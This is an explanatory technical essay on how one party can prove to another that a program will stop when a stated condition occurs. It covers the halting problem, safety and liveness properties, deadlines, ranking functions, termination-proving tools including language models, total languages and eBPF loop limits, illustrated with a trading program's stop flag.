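# How one party can prove to another that a computation will stop

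## What has to be true for a promise to stop to hold

In a promise to stop, one party (the operator) commits to another (the counterparty) that a program it runs will halt when a stated event (the stop condition) occurs. A program halts, or terminates, when it reaches a final state after finitely many steps. For example, a trading firm might promise its clearing house that its trading program will halt once the day's losses pass a certain limit. The clearing house would want more than the firm's word, and computer science offers several kinds of evidence: mathematical proofs about the program's source code (the text that programmers write), designs that make it impossible for a program to keep running, hardware that reports which software a machine has loaded, cryptographic certificates, and physical evidence that a process has ended. One modest concession the operator can make is read-only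 disclosure, which lets the counterparty read the source code but not change, build or run it.

### Four claims inside one promise

About the simplest program that could carry such a promise repeats three steps:

1. Run one work unit.
2. Read the stop flag.
3. If the flag is set, halt; otherwise go back to step 1.

The stop flag is a stored yes-or-no value that, once set, stays set. A work unit is one piece of the work the program exists to do, such as processing one batch of orders.

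A reader of this loop will probably feel that the matter is closed. But the promise concerns an event in the world and a process on a machine, and the source code is only a text. Before the counterparty can rely on the promise, four things have to be true:

- The code halts whenever the flag is set.
- When the stop condition occurs, something sets the flag.
- The operator's machine runs this code and not some other.
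- No copy runs on elsewhere, and nothing restarts the program once it has halted.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold. The loss figures might come from a feed that understates them, so that the flag stays clear despite ruinous losses, even though the code is correct. The firm might show the clearing house one version of the program and run another. The program might halt on time while a second copy keeps trading from another building. Or a supervisor script that restarts crashed programs might start it again a second later.

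Read-only disclosure gives direct evidence of whether the code halts whenever the flag is set. If the operator also discloses the code that sets the flag, the clearing house can see which number the program compares with which limit, but not whether the number is accurate. Disclosure gives no evidence for the last two claims, because the code is the same regardless of how many machines run it, if any. Those claims need evidence about the machines, such as attestation (a signed statement by hardware about the software it has loaded) and a way to account for copies and restarts.

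The promise also depends on every work unit halting. The program reads the flag only between work units, so if one never finishes, the program keeps running even with the flag set. The claim that every work unit halts may cover far more code than the loop's three lines, because the loop may call a work unit that is a million lines long.

### No method is right about every program

The halting problem is to determine, for any given program and input, whether the program halts on that input. No computable procedure does this correctly in every case, so logicians call the problem undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the usual proof in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* If such a procedure existed, we could use it to build a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and checks whether p would halt if given its own text. If p would halt, q loops forever;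 otherwise, q halts. When run on its own text, q would therefore halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument for this result in a 1952 book, and the phrase "halting problem" first appeared in print, on Hamkins and Nenu's account, in Martin Davis's 1958 book. Textbooks usually credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu find neither the problem nor this argument there, and observe that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Turing did prove that no procedure decides whether a program will ever print a given symbol. The two problems translate easily into each other, since one can treat printing the symbol as the trigger for a halt. Deciding whether a piece of code will ever write "set" into the stop flag is therefore, in general, as hard as deciding whether it will halt.

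Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. By Rice's theorem, a property of programs is undecidable if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text reads, and if some programs have it and others lack it. The proof turns a method for deciding the property into a method for deciding halting. We assume that a program that never halts lacks the property (if it has the property, we use the opposite property instead), and we choose some program b that has it. To find out whether program a halts on input i, we write a new program that first runs a on i and then behaves like b. The new program has the property exactly when a halts on i.

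The promise to stop falls under the theorem because it concerns what the program computes. If we treat the round at which the flag becomes set as the program's input, a number n, the promise is a statement about which values of n lead to a halt. Whether the source contains the line "if the flag is set, halt" is a question about wording, so anybody can check it with a text search. But finding the line shows very little about whether the promise holds, since the line may sit in a part of the program that no run reaches.

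These theorems only rule out a single method that accepts every program, always gives an answer, and is always right. They still allow methods that lack one of these properties. A method can refuse programs outside some restricted form, or answer "unknown" when it fails to find a proof. There may well also be a short, conclusive argument that a particular program halts. For example, we can tell that a work unit will halt if it counts down from 1,000 and stops at zero. Such arguments typically use a ranking function, a measure of the program's state that falls at every step and cannot fall forever.

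An operator who cites the halting problem as a reason for offering no proof is making a bad argument, because the counterparty has asked about only one program, which the operator chose and could have written so that a proof was easy to find. The counterparty should not take "unknown" as a sign of bad faith, since any given method will fail on some programs that do stop. But it is free to refuse a promise about a program that its method cannot handle, which matters if it suspects that the operator picked the program for that reason.

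Real computers have finite memory, whereas the theorems concern idealised machines with no such limit, but this difference does not help much in practice. A deterministic program running in a fixed memory with no outside input must eventually either halt or return to an earlier configuration, after which it repeats forever. In principle, one can wait and see which happens. But even a tiny memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible configurations, a number about three hundred thousand digits long, so the wait could be too long to be practical.

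### One run and every run

Suppose the clearing house watches the program run. If the program halts, the finished run proves that it stops. If it is still running after a week, the clearing house has learned only that it did not halt within a week.

As Hamkins and Nenu point out, an observer of the full computation can recognise a repeating loop when it occurs, so the hard cases are the runs that neither halt nor repeat. They borrow an example from number theory. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many. A program might have work units that each look for the next pair beyond the last one found. If there are only finitely many pairs, one of these work units will search through larger and larger numbers forever without repeating itself, and the program will never read its flag again. A reader may understand every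 line of the source and still be unable to tell whether this happens.

One run is also not enough, because the promise says that the program halts whenever the flag is set, and that might happen in round 3 or in round 3,000,000. A program might count its rounds and, when it finds the flag set, start a clean-up routine whose behavior depends on the count. Any program could serve as the clean-up routine, so proving the promise in general is at least as hard as proving that an arbitrary program halts on every input.

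Halting on every input is strictly harder to decide than halting on one. A finished run proves that a program halts on one input, but no number of finished runs proves that it halts on all of them, since there are always more inputs to try. Turing's diagonal argument, which Hamkins and Nenu set out for programs that print infinitely many digits, can be adapted to show that no method confirms every true claim of the form "this program halts on every input" and no false ones. Suppose such a method existed. Apply it to all programs in parallel, and list the ones it confirms as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Define a program q which, on input n, runs pₙ on n and returns the result plus one. Every program on the list always halts, so q does too, and q must appear on the list as some pₖ. But on input k, q returns one more than pₖ does, which is a contradiction.

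Hamkins and Nenu compare the halting problem and the digit-printing problem by their logical form. "This program halts on this input" has the form "there is a step at which it has halted". The digit-printing problem has the form "for every n there is a step at which the program has printed n digits". The promise to stop has the same form as the digit-printing problem, with n as the round in which the flag becomes set. Even a device that correctly answered every halting question would not be enough to decide every question of this second form. No fixed checking method, however good, will therefore let the counterparty certify every program that keeps the promise.

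### What an observer can confirm or refute

The clearing house might prefer to judge the firm by its record instead of reading its source code. In *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, Bollig (2026) distinguishes white-box systems, which have a model that accurately reflects the implementation, from black-box systems, which an observer knows only through their executions. Read-only disclosure supplies a white box only if the disclosed code is the code that runs. Otherwise, the counterparty has an accurate model of something that may not be the operator's process, and it must still rely on observing that process.

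How much observation can establish depends on a distinction between safety and liveness. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that halts repeats its final state forever, and a property as a set of such sequences. Write P for the property. Then:

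- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has some finite opening part such that no continuation of that part lies in P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening part, whatever has happened in it, has at least one continuation that lies in P.

A safety property is violated at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can repair the violation. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, and that always remains possible. Alpern and Schneider give termination as an example of liveness. However long a program has been running, it might still halt at the next step.

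They also prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. A realistic stop promise often contains both. For example, "After the flag is set, the program places no new orders, and it halts" has a safety part about the orders and a liveness part about halting. The two parts need different proofs. To prove the safety part, one shows that some fact stays true at every step. The liveness part requires a proof that the program cannot keep making progress forever without reaching the end, which a ranking function provides.

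The bare promise to stop is what computer scientists call a response property, meaning that whenever the stop condition occurs, the program later halts. In temporal logic this is written □(c → ◇h), where c is the stop condition, h is "the program has halted", □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "at this moment or some later one". An observer generally can't tell whether a response property holds by watching the system run. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the example "every request is eventually acknowledged" and conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for it. Any finite record of such a system could continue with acknowledgements or with requests that nobody ever answers, so no finite record can confirm or refute the property.

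The stop promise does somewhat better, because once the program has halted for good, no later event can break the promise. The promise means "either the program eventually halts, or the condition never occurs". Bollig classifies a formula of exactly this form as monitorable, meaning that at every point some further course of events would yield a definite verdict. The formula is not a safety property, and a finite record cannot always confirm it when it is true. The only definite verdict possible here is a favourable one. A halt confirms the promise, but no record can refute it, because however long the program has ignored its flag, its operator can still say that it will halt later.

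Even the favourable verdict assumes that the halt is final, which is again the claim about copies and restarts. If the operator can restart the program, a halt is only an acknowledgement of one request, and the counterparty is in the situation that Amjad and colleagues describe.

### What a deadline changes

The remedy is to add a time limit to the promise. Bounded response requires the program to halt (h) within a stated time τ whenever the condition (c) occurs. *Bounded Response*, a University of Kaiserslautern page on this pattern of requirement, gives the formula as □(c → ◇≤τ h). This is a safety property, which means that once a record shows a violation, nothing the program does afterwards can undo it. For example, if the condition occurs at noon and τ is one hour, a record of the program still running after one o'clock shows that the promise was broken.

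With "unknown" for a record that settles nothing, and on the assumption that a halt is final, the verdicts compare as follows.

| Record so far | Promise without a deadline | Promise with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Condition has not occurred, program running | unknown | unknown |
| Condition has occurred, program running, deadline not yet past | unknown | unknown |
| Program halted before the deadline | kept | kept |
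| Deadline past, program still running | unknown | broken |
| Program halted after the deadline | kept | broken |

A suitable deadline for the simple loop is easy to work out. In the worst case, the flag is set just after the program reads it, and the program runs one more full work unit before reading it again. If no work unit takes longer than ten minutes, the program halts within about ten minutes of the flag being set. The clearing house should add time for the delay between the condition being met and the flag being set. It should perhaps ask for a separate deadline for each of these two stages, since a record of only the losses and a late halt does not show which stage was slow.

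The counterparty should also want a limit on each response time rather than on the average, which an operator that handles many stop requests over the years might prefer to promise. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) shows that no finite series of observations can refute a claim that the long-run average response time is at most, or at least, some figure, because later responses can always bring the average back to that figure. A limit on each response can be refuted by a single late one.

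A deadline is useful only if the clock that measures it is reliable. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, argued that bounded response has many of the characteristics of safety, but he defined safety here relative to a condition such as the progress of time. He needed this condition because, in theory, an execution can take infinitely many steps without the clock ever reaching one o'clock. Bollig's treatment of timed systems excludes such executions and also assumes that the observer sees the same timestamps as the system. A counterparty has to secure these assumptions by other means. It needs a clock that the operator cannot slow down, and its own view of when the condition for stopping occurred and whether the program is still running. If all of this comes from the operator's logs, only the operator can see that a program has missed its deadline.

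A deadline also makes the halting question easier, at least for a single case. Gregory Chaitin remarks in *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* that anyone who wants to know whether a program halts within a year can run it for a year. (The counterparty cannot do this under read-only disclosure, which does not allow it to run anything.) But the promise covers every round in which the flag might become set, and checking all of them brings back a milder form of the difficulty. For example, a program might carry out a small part of a long search in each work unit, and stop reading the flag if the search ever succeeds. It keeps its deadline in all circumstances only if the search never succeeds, and no method can decide that for every search. Still, if a promise with a deadline is false, some finite run always exposes it, whereas there may be no finite evidence that a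 promise without a deadline has been broken.

The clearing house discovers the breach this way only after the losses have passed the limit and the program has kept trading past its deadline. If it wants assurance before then, it needs an argument based on the program's code that covers every round at once.

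## Proving from the source code that a program halts

A program that runs forever passes through an endless sequence of states. To prove that a program halts, one shows that no such sequence exists, usually with a ranking function. Suppose a work unit removes one order from a queue in each round and never adds any. The ranking function here is the length of the queue, which falls in every round and cannot fall forever. This proves, without running the unit, that it must end whichever orders the queue holds.

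Alan Turing argued this way in 1949 about a routine that computes factorials by repeated addition, in a three-page paper called *Checking a Large Routine*. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, looked for a rigorous general standard for proofs about programs, including proofs of termination. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, counts these two papers and a 1969 paper by Tony Hoare as the articles that started the study of program logics.

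### Measures that cannot fall forever

An order on a set is well-founded if one cannot keep moving to smaller elements forever. The whole numbers from zero upwards are well-founded, since from 1,000 one can step down at most 1,000 times. The integers are not, because the negative numbers have no smallest member. The positive fractions are not well-founded either, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on decreases forever.

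A ranking function assigns each state of the program a value from a well-founded set, so that every round of a loop leads to a smaller value. Manna and Waldinger call this the conventional method and credit it to Floyd. They explain that an infinite computation would pass certain points in the program's loops infinitely often, and the values at those points would form an infinite decreasing sequence, which a well-founded set does not contain.

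For loops over integers, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give a definition that one can check line by line. Let s be any state in which the loop starts another round, and s′ the state after that round. A function f is a ranking function if, for every such pair:

- f(s) ≥ 0
- f(s) > f(s′)

The value of the ranking function f may drop below zero after the last round of the loop, but not before. If f takes only integer values, it falls by at least one each round, which proves that a loop starting in state s ends after at most f(s) + 1 rounds.

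Most ranking functions work only if some other fact about the program holds. In the loop "while x > 0: x = x − y", the value of x is a ranking function if y is at least 1 in every round, but not if y might be zero. The prover therefore has to show first that y ≥ 1 whenever the program reaches the loop. Floyd's method handles this by attaching to each connection in the program's flow of control a proposition that must be true every time a run takes that connection. A proposition such as "y ≥ 1 at this point" is a safety property, meaning a claim that something never happens, so a proof that something eventually happens often includes a proof of a safety property.

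Li and colleagues note that every deterministic program that halts has a ranking function. The number of rounds remaining is one example. This doesn't help us find a ranking function, because a general method for computing that number would solve the halting problem. Practical tools search only for functions of some simple form, often linear functions such as ax + by + c for a program with two variables.

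### A loop that needs two measures

Suppose that each work unit of the trading program takes two integers, x and y, from a batch of orders and then runs this loop, which Li and colleagues use as their main example:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If y starts out negative, x grows at first, so x itself is not a ranking function. No other linear function will do either. Take any f(x, y) = ax + by + c. One round changes x to x − y and y to y + 1, so f falls by

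f(x, y) − f(x − y, y + 1) = ay − b.

This has to be positive in every state with x > 0. If a is not zero, we can choose a large y whose sign is opposite to that of a, which makes ay − b negative, so f rises in that round. (Li and colleagues choose y = b/a, but that need not be a whole number.) If a is zero, f is by + c, and b must be negative for f to fall. But then f drops below zero once y is large enough, and the loop may still have rounds to run because x can be as large as we like, so f fails in this case too.

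The loop always ends. As long as y is zero or less, it increases by 1 each round, so it must eventually become positive. From then on, every round subtracts at least 1 from x. Li and colleagues express this argument as the pair (−y, x), an example of a multiphase ranking function. In each round, one component of such a function must be at least zero at the start and decrease during the round, and every component before it in the list must already be negative and stay negative. The loop must have ended by the time the last component falls below zero.

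Starting from x = 5 and y = −2, the loop runs as follows.

| At the start of | x | y | −y | Component that falls in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5 | −2 | 2 | −y |
| Round 2 | 7 | −1 | 1 | −y |
| Round 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | −y |
| Round 4 | 8 | 1 | −1 | x |
| Round 5 | 7 | 2 | −2 | x |
| Round 6 | 5 | 3 | −3 | x |
| Round 7 | 2 | 4 | −4 | x |
| After round 7 | −2 | 5 | −5 | loop has ended |

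Someone who watched only the first three rounds would see x rise from 5 to 8 and might well conclude that the loop would never stop.

The same reasoning gives the exact number of rounds. Suppose x starts above zero and y starts at −m, where m is zero or more. After m + 1 rounds, y has reached 1 and x has grown by m(m + 1)/2. The next k rounds subtract 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 from x, and the loop ends at the first k for which this sum is at least the value x had grown to. For x = 5 and m = 2, x grows to 8, k is 4, and the total is 3 + 4 = 7 rounds, as in the table.

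No limit on the number of rounds holds for all inputs, because a large enough x keeps the loop running past any limit. But if the program refuses any batch with x above 1,000,000 or y outside the range −1,000 to 1,000, the formula gives a maximum of 2,733 rounds.

### From the work unit to the promise

The trading program runs a work unit, reads the stop flag, and then either halts or starts again. The program as a whole has no ranking function, and the firm would not want it to have one, because it should keep trading for as long as the flag stays clear. What needs a proof is the stretch between the moment the flag becomes set and the halt:

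1. The flag becomes set while the program is inside a work unit, or between units.
2. If the program is inside a unit, that unit ends, by the argument from (−y, x). If it has just read the flag and found it clear, it runs one more unit, which ends for the same reason.
3. The program reads the flag, which is still set.
4. The program halts.

This establishes the response property. With the limits on x and y, it also establishes bounded response, because the one full unit that may still have to run takes at most 2,733 rounds of the inner loop. To express this bound in minutes, the clearing house needs a limit on how long one round takes and how long the program waits for a batch.

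Step 3 depends on another safety property, that nothing clears the flag once it is set. This is obvious here because the unit assigns only to x and y. But in a language such as C, a program can write to memory through pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), and a faulty pointer anywhere in a million-line work unit could overwrite the flag. The clearing house would have to check all the code, even if only a small part contains loops.

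### Measures in order of priority

Another way to combine several measures is to rank them by importance, as a dictionary does with the letters of a word. In a lexicographic ranking function, every component stays at zero or above while the loop runs. In each round, some component falls and those before it do not change, while those after it may rise, fall or stay the same. For the work unit's loop, Li and colleagues give a function whose first component is 1 − y while y is zero or less and 0 afterwards, and whose second component is x. In the run from x = 5 and y = −2, the first component goes 3, 2, 1, 0 and then stays at 0 while x falls.

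Lexicographic functions can also prove that a program halts when nobody can bound its running time in advance. For example, a work unit may process orders in batches and learn the size of each batch only on opening it. At any point, b batches are left, and n orders are left in the current batch. Processing an order lowers n. Opening a batch lowers b but may raise n to any number. The pair (b, n) still proves that the unit ends, because b can fall only finitely many times, and while b stays the same, n can fall only finitely many times.

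But no ranking function with whole-number values exists for this unit. Such a function's starting value would limit the number of rounds, and there is no such limit because the next batch could contain any number of orders. An operator could therefore have a valid proof that its program stops and still be unable to name a deadline. A clearing house that wants a deadline should also ask for a cap on the batch size.

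### Many small arguments in place of one

Finding one ranking function for a large program is hard, though checking it is fairly easy. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2006) describes a tool called Terminator that makes the proof easier to find but harder to check. Terminator collects a set of simple measures, each of which can be used to show that the program cannot repeat one particular path forever. It doesn't need to order them, and a few useless ones do no harm.

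A proof that uses a set of measures needs a stricter check. For any two visits to the loop during a run, however many rounds apart, at least one measure in the set must be lower at the later visit than at the earlier one. Checking only that some measure falls in each round is not enough. For example, suppose a loop alternates between lowering x by one while raising y by one, and doing the reverse. Either x or y falls in every round, but after two rounds the program is back where it started. The loop fails the stricter check because neither x nor y is lower after two rounds.

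This is sufficient because of a theorem by Frank Ramsey. If we colour every pair of elements in an infinite set, using finitely many colours, some infinite subset has all its pairs the same colour. If the loop ran forever, some measure would fall between the earlier and later visit in each pair, and we could colour the pair by that measure. By Ramsey's theorem, some infinite series of visits would then have the same measure falling between every two. That measure would fall forever, which is impossible.

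Hurd checked this argument by computer in *Proof Pearl*. He says the result was not obvious to him. His proof is 500 lines long and took him four days. It shows that if Terminator's analysis of a program succeeds, the program terminates. The proof covers a mathematical description of the analysis, not the tool's own code, and Hurd considered a verified practical tool to be a long way off.

To check all pairs of visits, Terminator modifies a copy of the program. The modified program saves its state at one visit to the loop, which can be any visit. At every later visit it compares its current state with the saved one, and it goes to an error line if no measure has fallen. An ordinary safety checker then tries to prove that the error line is unreachable, whichever visit was saved. If it succeeds, its proof covers every pair. Terminator thus turns the question of whether a program halts into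 the question of whether it can reach an error line, which existing tools could already handle.

The whole search runs in a cycle:

1. Start with an empty set of measures.
2. Run the safety checker on the modified program. If the error line is unreachable, report that the program terminates.
3. Otherwise, take the path that the checker found, which consists of a way into a loop and a way round it.
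4. Look for a ranking function for that way round alone. If there is one, add it to the set and return to step 2. If not, report a possible failure to terminate.

One of Cook and colleagues' examples is a loop that runs while x < y. If z is greater than x, it adds 1 to x; otherwise it adds 1 to z. Terminator might first find the path that raises x, for which y − x is a ranking function. A later pass would find the path that raises z, for which x − z is a ranking function. With both functions in the set, the error line is unreachable, because between any two visits either x has risen and y − x has fallen, or only z has risen and x − z has fallen.

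The measures −y and x also pass this check for the trading program's work unit, but the 2006 version of Terminator would presumably not have found them. Its component for proposing measures searched for linear ranking functions, and the only path through the unit's loop has none. The operator could still supply the two measures with the code, and the clearing house would only need to check them.

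### Terminator on Windows drivers

Cook and colleagues tried Terminator on 23 device drivers, the programs through which Windows controls hardware. Each driver has five to ten routines that Windows calls and that must always return. This resembles the work unit problem, because Windows, like the outer loop, gets control back only when the routine ends. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006) report in a companion paper, *Terminator*, that the tool found eight termination bugs and took between 5 seconds and 44 hours per driver.

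Microsoft's Windows kernel developers confirmed all eight. One was in the driver that detects devices on serial ports, in a loop that read from a port until a buffer was full. Each pass added the number of bytes that another driver reported delivering to a running total. If the other driver reported success but delivered zero bytes, the total never grew and the loop never ended. The path that Terminator produced as evidence had 2,531 steps, and a person could easily have read the same few lines of code without noticing the bug.

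Besides the eight real bugs, Cook and colleagues list 65 false reports across the 23 drivers. Most came from loops over linked lists, in which each item stores the address of the next, because the tool could not measure a list's length. Others came from operations on individual bits. Only seven drivers had no reports of either kind. Running time depended on more than size. The largest driver, at 35,000 lines, took 44 hours, but one with 5,500 lines took 34.

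For a counterparty, the answer "terminating" from such a tool is much more useful than a report of possible non-termination, because it comes with an argument that covers every run. A report of possible non-termination is a reason to check a particular path, and about nine in ten of those reports in this experiment were false.

### Language models as provers

Researchers now compare termination tools at SV-COMP, an annual software verification competition. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested large language models on all 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 competition, without specially training them. Each task is to determine whether a C program halts on every input, and about two thirds of the programs do.

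In the competition, a correct "terminates" earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 32 points, and "unknown" scores zero. To guard against wrong answers, Sultan and colleagues drew ten answers from the model for each program and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. Scored this way, GPT-5 got 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 3,448, which would have put them second and third behind PROTON, the specialised tool that won. Both models did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads, meaning parts that run at the same time. A trading program in which a separate monitoring thread sets the stop flag is one example of such a program.

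When a model judged that a program might run forever, it also had to supply a witness, a description of an endless path that a separate tool could validate. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct verdicts of non-termination and 40.7% of Claude's came with a valid witness. Formatting errors explain little of this. GPT-5 made none, and the validator rejected its witnesses because of their content. The models did better when Sultan and colleagues asked for something simpler, a condition on the inputs under which the program runs forever, such as "x is negative and y is zero". Claude gave exactly the right condition in 87% of attempts on 40 short programs and in 77% of attempts on 40 programs involving products and squares.

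The verdict "terminates", which an operator making a promise would want to show, needed no evidence. A high score also gives the counterparty less reassurance about that verdict than one might think, because under the scoring rules, answering "terminates" raises a tool's expected score whenever the chance of being right is above about 94%. That may be sensible in a contest with thousands of programs, but the clearing house cares about one program, and a tool can score well while sometimes being wrong.

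RAINFALL, the system that Li and colleagues built, puts language models to a different use. The model proposes a ranking function by filling four gaps in the program's text: it declares variables to hold the measure, saves the old value at the start of each round, computes the new one at the end, and adds assertions that the measure falls, that it has not run out too early, and that the loop is over once it has. Three checks follow, and Li and colleagues illustrate each with a faulty proposal for the same loop as the trading program's work unit:

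- *Is the original code unchanged?* One proposal replaces x = x − y with x = x − 1. The measure x then works, but for a different program.
- *Are the assertions complete?* Another uses (−y, x) but omits the assertion that x falls once y is positive. A program in which x grew forever would pass as well.
- *Do the assertions hold in every run?* A third uses (−y, x − 2). Starting from x = 1 and y = 1, both components are already negative while the loop still has a round to run, so a safety verifier rejects the proposal and returns this case as a counterexample.

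RAINFALL sends the reason for each rejection back to the model, which can try again up to five times. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it proved termination for 333 of 358 C programs (93.0%). PROTON 2.1, which Li and colleagues say won the termination category at SV-COMP 2026, proved it for 311 (86.9%), and the two tools together proved it for 346. A small language model that PROTON's developers had trained for the task solved 15 by itself.

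All 358 programs terminate, so the figures measure how often each tool finds a proof. A program that always printed "terminates" would have been right every time. Li and colleagues restrict themselves to programs with a single loop, so the results are little evidence of how the tools would do on million-line work units. RAINFALL failed on nine programs in one of the two test sets, three of them because the verifier needed more than its allotted minute to confirm the model's correct proposal.

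A ranking function that passes the checks is equally valid whoever proposed it. The pair (−y, x) could come from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess, and the verifier would still have to show that it works in every round. If the verifier is sound, a careless or dishonest proposer can waste computing time but cannot make it accept a false proof. If the model saw the test programs in training, RAINFALL may succeed less often on new programs than on the test programs, but the proofs it finds are still valid.

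If the model gives a verdict without a proof, the counterparty can judge its reliability only from its record on other programs. Sultan and colleagues found that renaming functions and variables made no difference to the results, which is some evidence against memorisation, but they left tests on programs rewritten to mislead the model for future work. An operator who wanted to deceive the clearing house could try variants of a program on the model until it approved one that never halts. This would not work if the clearing house accepted only checked proofs.

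Under read-only disclosure, the clearing house can do the checking itself as long as it may load the source into its own tools. Terminator and RAINFALL insert their lines into a copy that the verifier analyses and nobody runs. If the firm shows its source only on a screen in a locked room, the clearing house can check only arguments that a person can follow by hand. The proof for the work unit's loop is short enough for that, but most of Terminator's proofs about drivers probably are not.

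### What a termination proof takes for granted

A proof of termination is about a mathematical model of the program, and the operator's machine can depart from that model in several ways.

**Integers may overflow.** In the arguments above, x and y are integers of unlimited size. Consider the loop "while i ≤ n: i = i + 1", which has the ranking function n − i. A signed 32-bit variable can hold at most 2,147,483,647, and on many systems adding one to that number gives a large negative number. If n is 2,147,483,647, i never exceeds it and the loop runs forever, despite the proof. Like earlier researchers, Li and colleagues leave overflow to a separate safety check. This check is easy for the work unit because, with the limits on x and y given earlier, x never exceeds 1,500,500 and y stays far smaller.

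**The model of the language may be wrong.** A verifier needs a precise model of what each instruction does, including pointer and bit operations. Terminator's model allowed bit operations more possible results than they really have, which led to false alarms but could not produce a false proof. Leaving out behavior that can occur is far more dangerous, because the proof then doesn't cover those runs.

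**Library calls may not return.** Programs constantly call code that other people wrote, and a verifier that cannot see this code has to make assumptions about it. In the serial-port driver, whether the loop ended depended on the other driver. Had Cook and colleagues assumed that every successful read delivers at least one byte, Terminator could have proved that the loop terminates, and the bug would have stayed in Windows. The clearing house should ask for a list of every outside call in the work unit, together with what the proof assumes about each one. A single request to a stock exchange that waits indefinitely for a reply would keep the work unit from finishing.

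**The scheduler may be unfair.** The scheduler is the part of an operating system that decides which program runs next, and it is fair if every program that is ready to run eventually gets a turn. A ranking function limits how many steps a program can take but doesn't guarantee that the program will get to take them. A work unit waiting for another thread to release shared data may wait forever if that thread never gets its turn. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that termination sometimes depends on fairness assumptions, and in 2006 they were working on a version of Terminator that could take them into account. If the operator suspends the trading program just after the flag is set, the program has not halted, and it could resume trading a month later and finish its work unit before it reads the flag. The firm controls the scheduler on its own machines, and the trading program's source code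 provides no evidence that the scheduler is fair, so the clearing house has to treat fairness as a further promise by the firm.

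## Building a program so that it must stop

A proof that an existing program will stop may be hard to find. The operator can avoid searching for one by using a language or platform that rules out endless runs. The counterparty then has to understand one general rule instead of a separate argument for each loop. But the rule excludes some useful programs or cuts them off before they finish.

### Languages in which every program halts

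In a total language, the compiler accepts only programs that halt on every input. Well-known examples are Agda and Rocq (formerly Coq), which people mostly use to write machine-checked proofs. The usual rule is that a recursive function may call itself only on a smaller piece of its input, such as the rest of a list after the first item. Every list is finite, so the calls must end. The compiler checks this rule before the program runs, and a clearing house can repeat the check if it is allowed to load the source into its own tools.

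The rule also rejects many programs that do halt. It rejects the loop in the trading program's work unit, for example, because the variable x sometimes grows. The firm could get the loop accepted by adding a counter that falls by one each round, starting from 2,733, the most rounds the loop can need under the limits on x and y. But the compiler doesn't check that 2,733 is enough. If the firm had miscalculated and written 1,000, the program would still halt, but it would leave some batches half finished.

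For any total language, some programs that always halt have no equivalent in that language. Applying the diagonal argument from the first section to a list of all the language's programs produces one. A total language therefore cannot express its own interpreter, because one could use the interpreter to write that program in the language.

The trading program as a whole should keep running while its flag is clear, so it does not fit the basic rule either. Agda and Rocq have a separate rule for such processes that requires each round to finish. The firm could instead write only the work unit in a total language.

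A total language sets no limit on how long a program takes. The Ackermann function is a standard example:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

The Ackermann function A(m, n) always halts, because (m, n) is a lexicographic ranking function, and Agda accepts the definition as it stands. But A(4, 2) is 2^65,536 − 3, a number with 19,729 digits, and evaluating the definition reaches it by adding one at a time.

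### Loops inside the Linux kernel

The same problem arises in practice in eBPF, a Linux feature that lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program that never returned could hang the machine, so the kernel runs a verifier on each program as it loads and rejects any that the verifier cannot show to be safe. The early rules allowed no loops and only a limited number of instructions, which together kept every run short (Alden, 2025, *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs*). The Linux kernel's *BPF Design Q&A* gives a limit of 4,096 instructions for programs from unprivileged users and a limit of 1 million on the instructions the verifier explores.

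Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) report in *Kernel extension verification is untenable* that under these rules the verifier often rejects correct programs, and that programmers have to split large programs into pieces to get them accepted. The kernel's developers have compensated by adding helper functions, ordinary kernel code that eBPF programs can call and the verifier does not check. Linux 5.18 had 249 of them, and about a third called at least 500 other kernel functions.

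One helper, bpf_loop, calls a given function a given number of times. LWN, a news site about Linux development, explained that the verifier can immediately confirm that such a loop ends, because the kernel counts the iterations. LWN also expected the limits on instructions and stack depth to rule out nested loops that run nearly forever.

A program that must stop can still run for a very long time. In slides for a Linux conference, Sahu gives an example that takes about two minutes, in which one bpf_loop makes 1,000 calls to a second, which prints a message 100,000 times. Jia and colleagues ran a program with nested loops for 800 seconds. They calculated that a program could run for millions of years if it had more nesting and used calls that pass control from one eBPF program to another.

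Sahu's example takes about 1.2 microseconds per message. The kernel lets bpf_loop repeat a function up to 8,388,608 times, so three nested loops at that limit would print 2^69 messages. At the same speed, that would take about 22 million years. All of these programs halt, but a guarantee that trading will stop within 22 million years is of no use to a clearing house.

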